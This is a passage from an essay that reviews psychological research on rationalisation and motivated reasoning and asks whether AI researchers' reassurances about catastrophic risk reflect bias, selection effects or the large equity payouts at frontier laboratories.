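Some of the explanations must have been false, since a participant who had picked a blonde woman could end up explaining that he liked her dark hair. Raters who didn't know which explanations were for real choices and which were for switched ones found no difference between them in emotion, detail or certainty, so we can't spot a confabulated reason by listening for hesitation. People also overrated their own alertness. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would notice if an experimenter switched the faces in such a study.

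People were no better at noticing switches between dissimilar faces than between similar ones, so the faces weren't unusually hard to tell apart. Hall (2010) found much the same with tastes and smells. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The experiment doesn't establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is normal and we need an argument before we accept any report as truthful. Even if people can be tricked into explaining a choice they didn't make, most of their explanations of real choices could still be true. Some participants also described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn, so they were still giving their real reasons after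 the switch. Others may have described what they liked about the face in front of them, without paying much attention to being asked why they chose it.

### One dollar and twenty dollars

Leon Festinger was interested in people who have more to justify than those comparing faces or stockings. His theory of *cognitive dissonance* holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done, and that they may change a belief to relieve that discomfort.

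For *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, and another half hour giving wooden pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then told some of them that his assistant hadn't turned up, and offered them one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next participant, who was really a student working for him, that the tasks were enjoyable and exciting. Later an interviewer, supposedly from an unconnected study, asked everyone to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

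Students who hadn't misled anyone gave an average rating of −0.45. Those paid twenty dollars to do so gave −0.05, and those paid one dollar gave +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith proposed that twenty dollars is a good enough reason to tell a small lie but one dollar isn't, so the badly paid students made themselves more comfortable by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so dull after all. Recordings of the conversations suggested that the badly paid students hadn't argued any harder than the well-paid ones.

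The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11. Five were suspicious, three refused the money, two told the woman the truth, and one demanded her phone number so he could explain later. Seven of the 11 came from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. If the students who wouldn't lie for a dollar were the ones who had found the pegs most tedious, leaving them out would have raised that group's average even if nobody had changed his mind.

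Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They had people write an essay against their own opinion, stressing to some that they were free to refuse and just telling others to write it. According to the theory, people who feel free have no excuse for what they wrote, so their opinions should move further. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They modelled their test on a 1983 experiment that had reported a huge effect with only ten people per group. They found no significant difference between people who had a choice and people who didn't.

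However, people who wrote either kind of essay did end up with different attitudes from people who wrote about something neutral. So arguing for a position does seem to change what people think of it, but perhaps not because they feel uncomfortable about having freely done so. They may instead persuade themselves by thinking up arguments, an explanation that psychologists had proposed before 1959. A defender of the theory could answer that people who were told to write the essay also knew they could refuse, and felt responsible too. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, replies to commentators that the replication and the field's many underpowered studies raise substantial concerns about the method. Vaidis and colleagues didn't repeat the dollar experiment, but its result, from 60 students, now looks like weak evidence for a general theory of self-justification.

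### How far people can believe what they like

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that there are limits to how far people can believe what suits them. It cites the one-dollar students, who had told the woman that the afternoon was exciting but gave it an average rating of only 1.35 out of 5. In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would "persuade a dispassionate observer", and accept the conclusion only if they can. They search their memory for supporting evidence and don't notice that they are searching selectively.

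Kunda and her colleagues tested this by leading some people to believe that introversion was an advantage and others that extraversion was. The first group rated themselves as less extraverted than the second did, and this held for both extraverts and introverts. But the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In a related study, people who had learned to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts.

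Critics in the 1970s had argued that such results don't require any wishful thinking. A student who has done well and hears that introverts do well has some reason to think she is fairly introverted. Kunda answered partly with dissonance experiments, in which people seemed to change their attitudes only when they felt agitated and couldn't blame the feeling on something else. That answer is weaker now that Vaidis and colleagues have cast doubt on a standard form of those experiments. The selective memories fit her theory well, but they don't rule out the critics' explanation.

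If Kunda is right, rationalisations should be respectable arguments, because people have to convince themselves first. Clever, well-read people should be able to find such arguments for more conclusions than other people can. This doesn't make a good argument any worse, but we can infer little from its quality about whether it persuaded the person making it.

### When a rationalisation teaches something

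Cushman thinks psychologists have judged rationalisation too harshly, though he grants that it can look like a plain mistake. In one experiment, people wrongly believed they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more.

Cushman defends rationalisation on the grounds that much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which often contain useful information. A baby who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If she then concludes that heights are dangerous, her conclusion is true, even though it isn't why she pulled back. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". An adult who keeps avoiding a colleague, and later decides that the man is untrustworthy, may also have been responding to something real.

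The lesson can only be as good as the habit or instinct behind it. Babies pull back from edges because their ancestors were more likely to survive if they avoided falls. A habit of doing whatever earns praise at work mostly reflects what gets praised, and no instinct evolved to deal with smarter-than-human machines. Cushman claims only that rationalisation is useful on average, so he can accept that it sometimes misleads.

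Altay and Mercier (2020) object that he is wrong about the purpose of rationalisation. They agree that it evolved, but they think the data suggest that it protects people's reputations rather than helping them reason better. If so, people will tend to find reasons that their audience accepts, whether or not those reasons contain any lesson. But such reasons can still affect what people do because, as Altay and Mercier point out, our peers hold us to account. Once Tom has told everyone that he moved for the training, he may feel obliged to turn up to it.

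### Three signs, and an innocent explanation for each

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter has set the cause of a person's choice, so we have to compare what she says with what she does over time. The definition of rationalisation suggests three things to look for.

A rationalisation appears after the choice. A reason can't have influenced someone who hadn't yet thought of it in any form. If Tom's messages before the move are all about his girlfriend, and he first mentions the training a year later, the training probably wasn't why he moved to Lisbon. But perhaps nobody had asked him why he was moving, or perhaps, like the nurse, he acted on his reason before he could put it into words. He may also have discovered the training after he arrived, and sincerely be giving it as a reason to stay.

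A rationalisation is also easy to replace. If a choice depends on a reason, someone who loses the reason should become at least a little less sure of the choice. Suppose a friend convinces Tom that the training is poor, and he answers that he really came for the weather. After a wet winter, he says it was the food. If he is just as determined to stay each time, his choice did not depend much on any of these reasons.

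Tom may not be rationalising. People often have several reasons for a decision, and if one of four fails, the other three may be enough. Moving back might also be worse for Tom than staying, even if he was wrong to come. And people are right not to change their lives every time they lose an argument, because otherwise the best debater they knew would make their decisions for them. It helps to know whether Tom had mentioned the weather and the food before his friend attacked the training.

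Finally, people tend to apply a rationalisation only where it suits them. A consideration that really moves someone should also move her in similar cases. If Tom says that training matters to him more than anything, but he turned down a better course in his home town, we may wonder how much it matters. But the cases may differ in some way we don't know about. Perhaps he was looking after his father that year. People also fail to live up to reasons they sincerely accept, as a doctor may when she smokes but warns her patients not to.

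These signs are inferences from what rationalisation is, and none of the experiments above tested them on major decisions, so we don't know how often they mislead. Several signs together are more convincing than one alone, especially when someone has looked for innocent explanations and found none. The signs apply in the same way to reasons for refusing a job as to reasons for taking it.

### From stockings to careers

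Most people probably know more about why they took their job than participants in the stockings study knew about why they preferred the pair on the right. People sometimes spend months choosing a job, but only a few seconds choosing a face. In the study by Johansson and colleagues, participants noticed more of the switches when they could take as long as they liked, although they still missed most of them. Careers also differ from one another, unlike the identical stockings, so people can have real reasons to report. By Nisbett and Wilson's own theory, people explain themselves correctly when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, as a large salary or an inspiring teacher is.

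They may still miss the influence of the people around them. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people witness an emergency, the less likely any one of them is to help. However they asked, their participants said the presence of others had not affected them. Someone whose friends all work in the same industry might give the same answer and be just as wrong.

Careers also give people more to justify and more time to do it. Cushman cites a study in which people thought a horse was more likely to win after they had bet on it, and a career is a much larger commitment. To find out whether big commitments change beliefs in the same way, psychologists need to study people who have made them. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the 2024 replication, therefore discusses research on military conscription, fraternity hazing and prophetic groups.

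People can also misremember their past opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds as a result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students reported their new opinion as the old one. Students in a control group remembered correctly. If people can lose track of an opinion in a week, someone who explains why she chose her career ten years ago may be telling us why she likes it now. A letter she wrote before accepting the job would be better evidence, although she would also have been trying to impress its reader.

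## Whether AI researchers are rationalising

People who accuse AI researchers of rationalising usually want a reason to disregard their reassurances. Set out in steps, the accusation is:

1. AI researchers committed themselves to the work before they weighed its risks.
2. Admitting that the risks are serious would threaten their careers and their view of themselves as good people.
3. People in that position tend to accept reassuring arguments, good or bad.
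4. So AI researchers' reassurances deserve little weight.

"Rationalising" is a slightly misleading name for this. If a researcher knows she went into AI out of curiosity and later persuades herself that the danger is small, she is guilty of motivated reasoning, but she isn't wrong about her motives. She rationalises only if she comes to believe that she stays because the danger is small, when she would stay anyway.

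### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio provides the best first-person evidence for the accusation. He is a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Hinton. In May 2023 a BBC headline said that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denied saying so and tried to explain what he had been going through.

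He began research in 1986, and for most of his career his focus was "purely scientific". He hoped to find a few simple principles that explain intelligence, much as a few laws of physics explain a great deal. His systems were so far from human ability that he didn't think about how people might misuse them. When industry took up the technology, he thought more about its effects on society, mainly the good ones. He worked on drug discovery and climate change, and his discussions with social scientists led to the Montreal Declaration, a 2017–18 statement on responsible AI.

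Bengio then read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI if its behaviour doesn't match their intentions. He says he understood the warning intellectually but hadn't digested what it meant for his own career. He still thought AI research was on a good course and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

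He had reasons, which he says were still common in the field in 2023. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he expected society to benefit from weaker systems long before then. He also thought human-level AI would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two it began to impress him. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned visibly better, although he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He was now 90 percent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

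He found the change painful because it meant questioning the value of his work and of himself. That August he told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. He thought it was human nature to brush such thoughts aside or turn to reassuring arguments.

This matches the accusation closely, and it is more convincing because Bengio is accusing himself. But AI systems in 2019 were incompetent compared with people, so he may simply have made a bad forecast and corrected it when better evidence arrived. He signed the letter about four months after ChatGPT came out, which is quick for someone who had been in the field since 1986.

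Bengio's own research supports the harsher reading. He took comfort in the distance to human-level AI while working to shorten it. He was trying to get neural networks to reason slowly and deliberately, which he thought they needed to do and couldn't. The better he expected this research to go, the less comfort he should have taken from the distance. Yet he says he never thought to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous.

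He also wrote all this after he had changed his mind, and people's memories of their old opinions are unreliable. He may remember being more evasive than he was, if only because avoiding the question makes a better story than getting it wrong. Bengio's publications can show that he continued the same research after reading Russell, but not whether he was avoiding the thought of disaster or just didn't find it likely.

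### How many researchers fit the accusation

Hinton, like Bengio, wishes he had thought about safety earlier. Altman differs from them, at least as the founder of a company, because he published his warning about superhuman AI before he helped found OpenAI. People who join a frontier laboratory in 2026 have probably heard its chief executive talk about catastrophe. Some of them may have studied machine learning for six years before they thought seriously about the danger, but it is no longer plausible that they had never heard of it.

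Committing early isn't suspicious in itself, either. Medical students learn about the worst parts of medicine after they enrol, and we don't dismiss doctors' opinions about medicine. What matters is how people respond when they learn about the risks.

The claim that researchers have too much to lose by admitting the danger is weaker than it sounds. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and kept his job at Anthropic. In some laboratories, saying such things may even help a researcher's standing. It is much harder for an employee to conclude that she ought to stop building AI. She can avoid that conclusion by denying the danger, or by admitting it and telling herself that things would be worse without her. People who suspect researchers of wishful thinking should therefore be at least as suspicious of "it's better that I do it" as of "the risk is small".

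Bengio's case is mainly about self-image. He was a tenured academic, and TIME reports that the higher salaries in industry never tempted him. If he reasoned badly, he did so without a large salary to protect, so removing the financial incentive wouldn't eliminate rationalising.

Nobody has measured how often researchers in this position accept bad arguments because they are comforting. If Kunda is right, people can believe what suits them only if they can make a respectable case for it, and AI researchers have several such cases available. The link in Field's survey between wanting AGI soon and trusting the off switch doesn't settle whether researchers are rationalising, because either attitude could have produced the other.

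### What developers told Ezra Klein

The journalist Ezra Klein moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018 and made a point of spending time with people who work on AI. Many told him that it might end in calamity, so he often asked why they worked on it. Klein (2023) reports in *This Changes Everything*, a New York Times column, that their first answers differed, but after "a few pushes" many answered from something like the AI's point of view. They felt a responsibility to bring this new form of intelligence into the world.

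The researchers' last answer to Klein, that they have a duty to a new form of intelligence, may be their real motive, and the earlier answers may be what they tell visitors. But people whose reasons have just failed may also offer whatever reason they have left, and such a grand duty is hard to argue with. In that case, the last answer is the least reliable one. To tell which explanation is right, Klein would have needed to ask again a month later, or find out whether the same people had talked about this duty before anyone challenged them.

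He also paraphrases people's answers without quoting any, and he doesn't say how many people he asked. He stresses that he means many of them, not all. But he gathered the answers in private conversations over several years, which is more than most surveys can offer. If he heard them correctly, some developers accepted that the risk was high and had found a purpose that seemed to justify it, rather than reassuring themselves.

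Klein also wondered whether people lose perspective when they work too closely with a technology. He remembered that the wildest claims about cryptocurrency were most popular among those "closest to the code". He didn't dismiss AI for that reason, because he could see what it was already doing. People who work closely with a technology usually know more about it and have more reason to like it, so an outsider who ignores them because of their bias also misses what they know.

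### Kulveit on why comforting stories spread

While Bengio and Klein describe individuals, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) why a whole community might drift towards comforting ideas without anyone setting out to deceive. He is mostly concerned with successionism, but his explanation would cover milder reassurances too.

Kulveit starts with five sources of tension. People who build AI want to be the heroes of their own lives, yet most of them know the basic arguments that their work is dangerous. It is sad to think that machines may make human talents irrelevant, and dreadful to think about everyone dying. People also want to be on the winning side of history, so resisting something that looks inevitable is uncomfortable. For centuries technology has mostly made life better, so the idea that the next technology could be a disaster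 conflicts with what people expect. He thinks these tensions are strongest in people who expect AGI soon or know the people building it.

The next step in the argument is that people constantly combine old ideas, alter them and repeat them to one another. Most of the results don't spread, but a story that relieves a common tension makes people feel better, so they remember it and pass it on, without anyone having to design it. In this case, the stories most likely to spread are that the builders are heroes, that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good.

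Several stories can help researchers feel less bad about building AI that may be dangerous. Kulveit mentions the claims that it is better if the good guys develop AGI, that one must be close to the work to make it safe, and that the risk isn't very high. Successionism, the view that it would be good for AI to replace us, is a rarer and more radical solution. Researchers who accept it no longer have to feel bad about bringing that replacement closer. The view can draw on existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, concern for beings unlike ourselves, the picture of AI systems as our children, and the belief that progress is unstoppable.

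A story can spread because it is comforting and still be true. Kulveit says he is explaining why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true, though he considers it false and dangerous. He hopes that people who know about the process will resist it a little better, and advises them to pause when an elegant answer to their worries also makes them look heroic.

Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but he gives examples of successionist writing without measuring who feels the tension or who adopts which story. The explanation also relies on cognitive dissonance, and the 2024 replication cast doubt on some of the evidence for that theory. Many researchers may have no tension to relieve, since most of those in Field's survey knew little or nothing about one of the basic arguments that AI could be dangerous. One reader of Kulveit's post similarly suggested that most successionists never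 feel the fear or sadness he describes because they assume from the start that progress is good.

If his account is right, however, successionism should be more common among builders who take the danger seriously than among those who think of AI as a harmless tool. Researchers could test this with an anonymous survey inside the laboratories.

### An explanation that fits almost any belief

Kulveit posted his essay on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who fear AI, and some of them objected. One argued that if we explain people's views by the comfort they bring, and ignore the possibility that people reasoned their way to them, we risk discrediting almost every belief. The same reader pointed out that fear of AI could be explained this way too. The economist Tyler Cowen has apparently suggested that this fear appeals to people partly because they feel they possess a secret, important insight.

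Kulveit answered that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving tension. Many spread because they are useful, like the idea of stopping at a red light. Successionism doesn't help anyone predict what they will see, make things or coordinate with others, so its spread needs another explanation. He also rejected the suggestion that it spreads because its arguments are good. He said that questions about ultimate value are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any answer, and that almost no philosophers endorse the successionist one.

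This answer works for beliefs about traffic, since drivers who get them wrong soon find out, but not for beliefs about superintelligence. Nobody has observed a superintelligent machine, so experience can't quickly correct either the people who expect it to kill us or those who expect it to cure us. Kulveit partly concedes this when he calls the spread of worries about AI extinction a "somewhat strange and interesting case" too. His remark about philosophers is a better reason to doubt successionism, but it is an ordinary argument that the view is mistaken and has nothing to do with how the idea spreads.

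Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, raised the related objection that someone could write nearly the same post about "AI safety", and that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the ideas of people who predict doom, and agreed that he could have used several examples instead of one. He also remarked that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is". If he is right, that is a reason to be careful with such explanations. They would make people doubt true beliefs as well as false ones, so a reader's doubt afterwards would be very little evidence of whether the belief is true.

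### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Philosophers use the term *genetic fallacy* for concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence for the structure, but other chemists tested the idea and it held up.

But the origin of a belief sometimes does matter. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with a man who believes that his friend Tom has had a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. If he believed it only because he had always pictured Tom with a son, that would explain the belief just as well but give it no support.

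A *debunking argument* is meant to show that a belief is in that second position. Guy Kahane set out the usual form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process doesn't track the truth about the matter. The conclusion is that the person's belief is unjustified. The belief may still be true, just as a room may be at 20 degrees when its thermometer is stuck at 20.

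To debunk a researcher's belief that AI is safe enough to build, a critic would have to show that the researcher would have held it whatever the evidence. Finding that the belief is comforting doesn't establish this, since the researcher may also have evidence for it. Bengio's old view did respond to evidence, because he gave it up when ChatGPT appeared, though it may have responded slowly. A belief with a bad origin can also acquire good support later, as Kekulé's did, so the critic has to consider what the researcher has learned since.

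A made-up example shows how partial bias weakens testimony. Suppose you think it equally likely that the risk of building some system is acceptable or unacceptable. If an unbiased researcher who gets such questions right nine times in ten tells you it is acceptable, you should be 90 percent confident that it is. Suppose instead that you hear this from a biased researcher, who says "acceptable" 98 times in 100 when the risk is acceptable, but also 60 times in 100 when it isn't. His reassurance should raise your confidence only from 50 to 62 percent.

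If he would say "acceptable" in every case, his answer is no evidence either way, so your confidence should stay at 50 percent rather than fall. Someone who had trusted him completely should become more worried when she discovers his bias, but only because his answer had reassured her more than it should have.

The biased researcher is much more informative when he says the risk is unacceptable. He says so 40 times in 100 when it is unacceptable and only twice in 100 when it isn't, so his warning should make you about 95 percent confident that it is. This is why it was striking when Bengio and Hinton spoke out in 2023 against the value of their own life's work. Such warnings become less informative over time, though. Bengio now has a public reputation for warning about AI, and it would be embarrassing for him to reverse his position.

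### The same accusation against the critics

A warning is stronger evidence only when it goes against the interests of the person giving it, and people disagree about whether AI companies' warnings do. Some critics think talk of extinction is a kind of advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Klein attributed this view to many people in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased algorithms. Klein said they see those who warn about superintelligence as participants, "wittingly or not", in a "ridiculous hype system" that sends money to a handful of companies.

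In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they and others were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before these companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger systems. They add that Altman, despite his warning in 2015, spoke to Congress in 2023 about matters such as privacy and disinformation and didn't mention extinction. The address would have been an excellent opportunity for an executive using extinction to sell his product, although he might also have expected frightened legislators to restrict it.

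This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the warnings, but it doesn't show that the people who warn have nothing at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares have built their careers on the danger of superintelligence, and they would be humiliated if superintelligence turned out to be easy to control. Safety researchers have jobs because other people think AI is dangerous. Many also have friends who share their fears, and might lose some of those friends if they announced that everything would probably be fine.

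Pessimism can relieve tension, just as reassuring stories can. The example here is only one LessWrong reader's reflection about himself, in response to Kulveit. He wondered whether he found pessimism comfortable. If you already think disaster is almost certain, more bad news hardly hurts, and it is a relief to feel that the fate of the world doesn't depend on whether you personally are good enough.

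Bengio warns people on both sides about self-serving bias and about looking only for evidence that confirms their view, and says that he probably still has such biases himself. He also writes that he often thought about his grandson, who was then 20 months old. Loving a small child is a good reason to care whether AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. If we discount Bengio's earlier optimism because it protected his self-image, we should also ask whether fear for his grandson now biases him in the other direction.

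In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but that there is no standard argument for them to answer. If a critic abandons each argument as soon as someone refutes it but stays just as afraid, that is a sign of rationalisation, as it would be in a builder. It is not a sign of rationalisation if several critics have different arguments, because none of them need have changed their argument. Anyone who wants a single argument to test can use the one Yudkowsky and Soares set out in their book.

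Evidence that one side's biases were stronger could justify discounting that side much more than the other. Pay may provide some, since frontier laboratories pay much more than most of their critics can earn. But people are bad at comparing biases when they have a side themselves. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines the habit of rejecting what others tell us by calling them biased. The words in brackets are the important part of the title, because people notice an opponent's salary more easily than how much they themselves would hate to disappoint their friends.

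### Testimony and arguments

The accusation therefore gives outsiders a reason to discount what researchers say on their own authority, but it doesn't refute their arguments. Clune argues that automated methods can find faults in AI models that human testers miss, and anyone can examine those methods without knowing his motives. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise ask readers to set aside the schemes of executives and consider whether anyone can build an AI that would stay friendly after it surpassed human intelligence. They also mention that a Nobel laureate, the late Pope and a chair of the US Federal Trade Commission share their concern, but readers would again be relying on testimony. The Pope, for example, had no shares in an AI company but also no special knowledge of how AI systems behave.

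In practice, arguments and testimony are often mixed. When a laboratory argues that it should release a system because its safeguards work, outsiders may have to take its word that they do. A motivated researcher can also mislead people with individually sound arguments by looking only for those that favour her project. Readers can correct for this by seeking out the best arguments from her opponents, who have probably been just as selective in the other direction. The motives of a laboratory's staff matter most when an argument relies on a premise that only the laboratory can check, because readers can't do much to correct for bias there.

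## Pay, status and the selection of who stays

A *selection effect* is a pattern in a group that comes from who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. A laboratory can be full of people who think the danger is small, without any of them having fooled themselves, because people who think it is large may never have applied.

Suppose 1,000 researchers could work on smarter-than-human AI, and each has honestly estimated the risk that it ends in catastrophe. The estimates are split evenly among 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, so the average is 15.2 percent. Everyone whose estimate is above 15 percent then declines to do the work. Even though nobody has changed their mind, the average estimate among the 600 who remain is 5.3 percent, about a third of the original figure.

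A journalist who interviewed the 600 would find sincere people who had thought about the risk and broadly agreed with one another. The 400 who declined have an average estimate of 30 percent, and if they started a campaign against superintelligence, she would find the same sincerity and agreement among them. Agreement within either group is weak evidence that the group is right, because the people who disagreed went elsewhere. We can't tell from the example which group is closer to the truth.

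The same process can reduce the share of researchers in a field who have examined its goal, because those who haven't examined it have no reason to leave over it. Suppose that 300 of another 1,000 researchers have asked themselves whether anyone should build superintelligence, and that half of those 300 quit because of their answer. Of the 850 who are left, 150 have examined the goal, so the share has fallen from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

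### Selection in real laboratories

People at frontier laboratories don't much resemble the 600. Amodei and Nanda, for example, both put the risk of disaster at 10 percent or more. Some people join a laboratory because they are worried and hope to make its systems safer, which raises the average level of worry there. The University College London survey also found that existential risk was about as common a worry in industry as in academia. It should be less common in industry if worried people avoided working there, though most of industry is very different from OpenAI or Anthropic.

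To measure this selection, someone would have to ask machine learning students for their estimates before they apply for jobs, then ask them again every year, including those who turn down an offer and those who later leave. If selection is occurring, students who join a frontier laboratory will have given lower estimates beforehand than students who decline, and people who leave will have given higher estimates than people who stay.

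If people who took jobs at AI companies and people who turned them down gave the same risk estimates beforehand, and the estimates of those who joined then fell, selection in who joined can't explain the later difference between the groups. Motivated reasoning might explain it, but the new employees may also have learned something reassuring at work. Checking whether estimates fell most among those with the most shares would help distinguish the two explanations.

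A single survey of current staff can't distinguish between these possibilities, and nobody seems to have published a study that follows researchers over time. Laboratories could start one now, since they know whom they hired, who turned them down and who resigned.

### Shares worth millions

Pay also affects who stays. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of them, according to Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026). That averages almost $44 million each. A few enormous holdings raise the average, but most of the staff are rich. 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian article that relays CNN's figures, reports that about 5,100 employees have more than $1 million, up to 2,800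 have more than $10 million and around 600 have more than $100 million.

Andrew Benson, whose company tracks shares in private firms, told CNN that staff turnover at Anthropic had been very low and that the prospect of a payout had definitely deterred people from leaving. He may be right, but turnover would also be low if staff enjoyed the work or believed in the company's mission.

Shares worth this much probably keep some employees from leaving when they become worried about the risk. An engineer who comes to think the risk is 20 percent might quit an ordinary job over it, but she could lose a fortune by leaving this one too early. We therefore can't infer much about how worried she is from her decision to stay.

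The money can also attract people who have never given superintelligence much thought. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its staff have joined since then, when doing so was already an obvious way to get rich. Joining in 2021 was much riskier, and nobody could count on getting rich from it, so money is a poor explanation of why the earliest staff joined.

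OpenAI's stock pay is also high, averaging $1.5 million per employee, about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. This pay equaled 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent at 18 technology companies. But Fortune (2026) reports that Altman has no shares in OpenAI and a salary of $76,000, so pay explains his choices much less well than it might explain his employees'.

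Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) reports that employees of the two companies had already cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. An Anthropic share sale planned that February was open only to people who had worked there for at least a year (The Business Times, *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*). In November Anthropic let everyone except the founders sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, whereas most companies make staff wait three to six months.

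This creates a rough test. If the promise of a payout was keeping worried people in their jobs, some of them should resign once they have sold enough equity, and those who leave should be more worried than those who stay. A rise in resignations alone wouldn't show this, because people who suddenly have $10 million also leave for other reasons, such as starting a company.

### Profit, power and a founder's journal

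Hinton told Rogelberg that for the owners of AI companies, "what's driving the research is short-term profits". He was describing other people's motives, and his claim doesn't fit the early history well. There were better ways to make a quick profit in 2010 than DeepMind, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit.

The website Keep the Future Human, which opposes the race to AGI, gives a different explanation. It accepts that companies want profits, and argues that the largest would come from AI that can replace workers outright, since even a fraction of global spending on labour would be worth trillions of dollars a year. But it argues that those who deliberately pursue superintelligence really want power, including the power to decide who gets to use it and how. It also says these aims are seldom stated openly, which makes the claim hard to check from public statements.

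In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of plotting to enrich themselves by turning a charity into a business, which they deny (New India Abroad). His lawyers relied on private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk over OpenAI's future.

Fortune (2026) quotes the notes, parts of which the judge had included in an order. That September Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In May 2026 he testified that his OpenAI stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

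Brockman's notes are better evidence than an interview because he wrote them at the time, apparently only for himself. They show that he was thinking about his own wealth when he considered what OpenAI should become, and that he wanted control over the decision. This lends some support both to the suspicion of greed and to the suspicion of a wish for power.

But these lines come from a longer journal, and The Information describes how Musk's lawyer presented them to make Brockman look greedy. Brockman may have sincerely believed that his work would benefit humanity even as he wondered how to become a billionaire. He wrote the lines in 2017, so they don't show why he helped found a nonprofit two years earlier.

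Another entry shows that Brockman wasn't hiding the problem from himself, at least when he wrote it. After he and Altman assured Musk in November 2017 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that if they were "doing b-corp" (running a type of for-profit company) three months later, "then it was a lie" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

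The court never decided what had motivated the founders, because an advisory jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims for that reason (The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Musk said he would appeal. His own motives are also open to question, since he now runs a competitor. In an earlier order, the judge noted evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

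### What earns a paper its place

Academics don't usually get shares in a frontier laboratory, but they do have careers to advance, and in machine learning that depends largely on getting papers into a few conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined what successful papers present as good. They read the main non-technical parts of the 100 most cited papers from those two conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked every quality that a sentence treated as desirable.

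Performance appeared as a value in 96 percent of the papers, generalisation (working well beyond the original data) in 89 percent and novelty in 77 percent. Sixty-eight percent didn't mention any social need the work might meet, and only 4 percent made a rigorous case that it met one. Of the 100 papers, 98 never mentioned that the work could have bad effects, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it.

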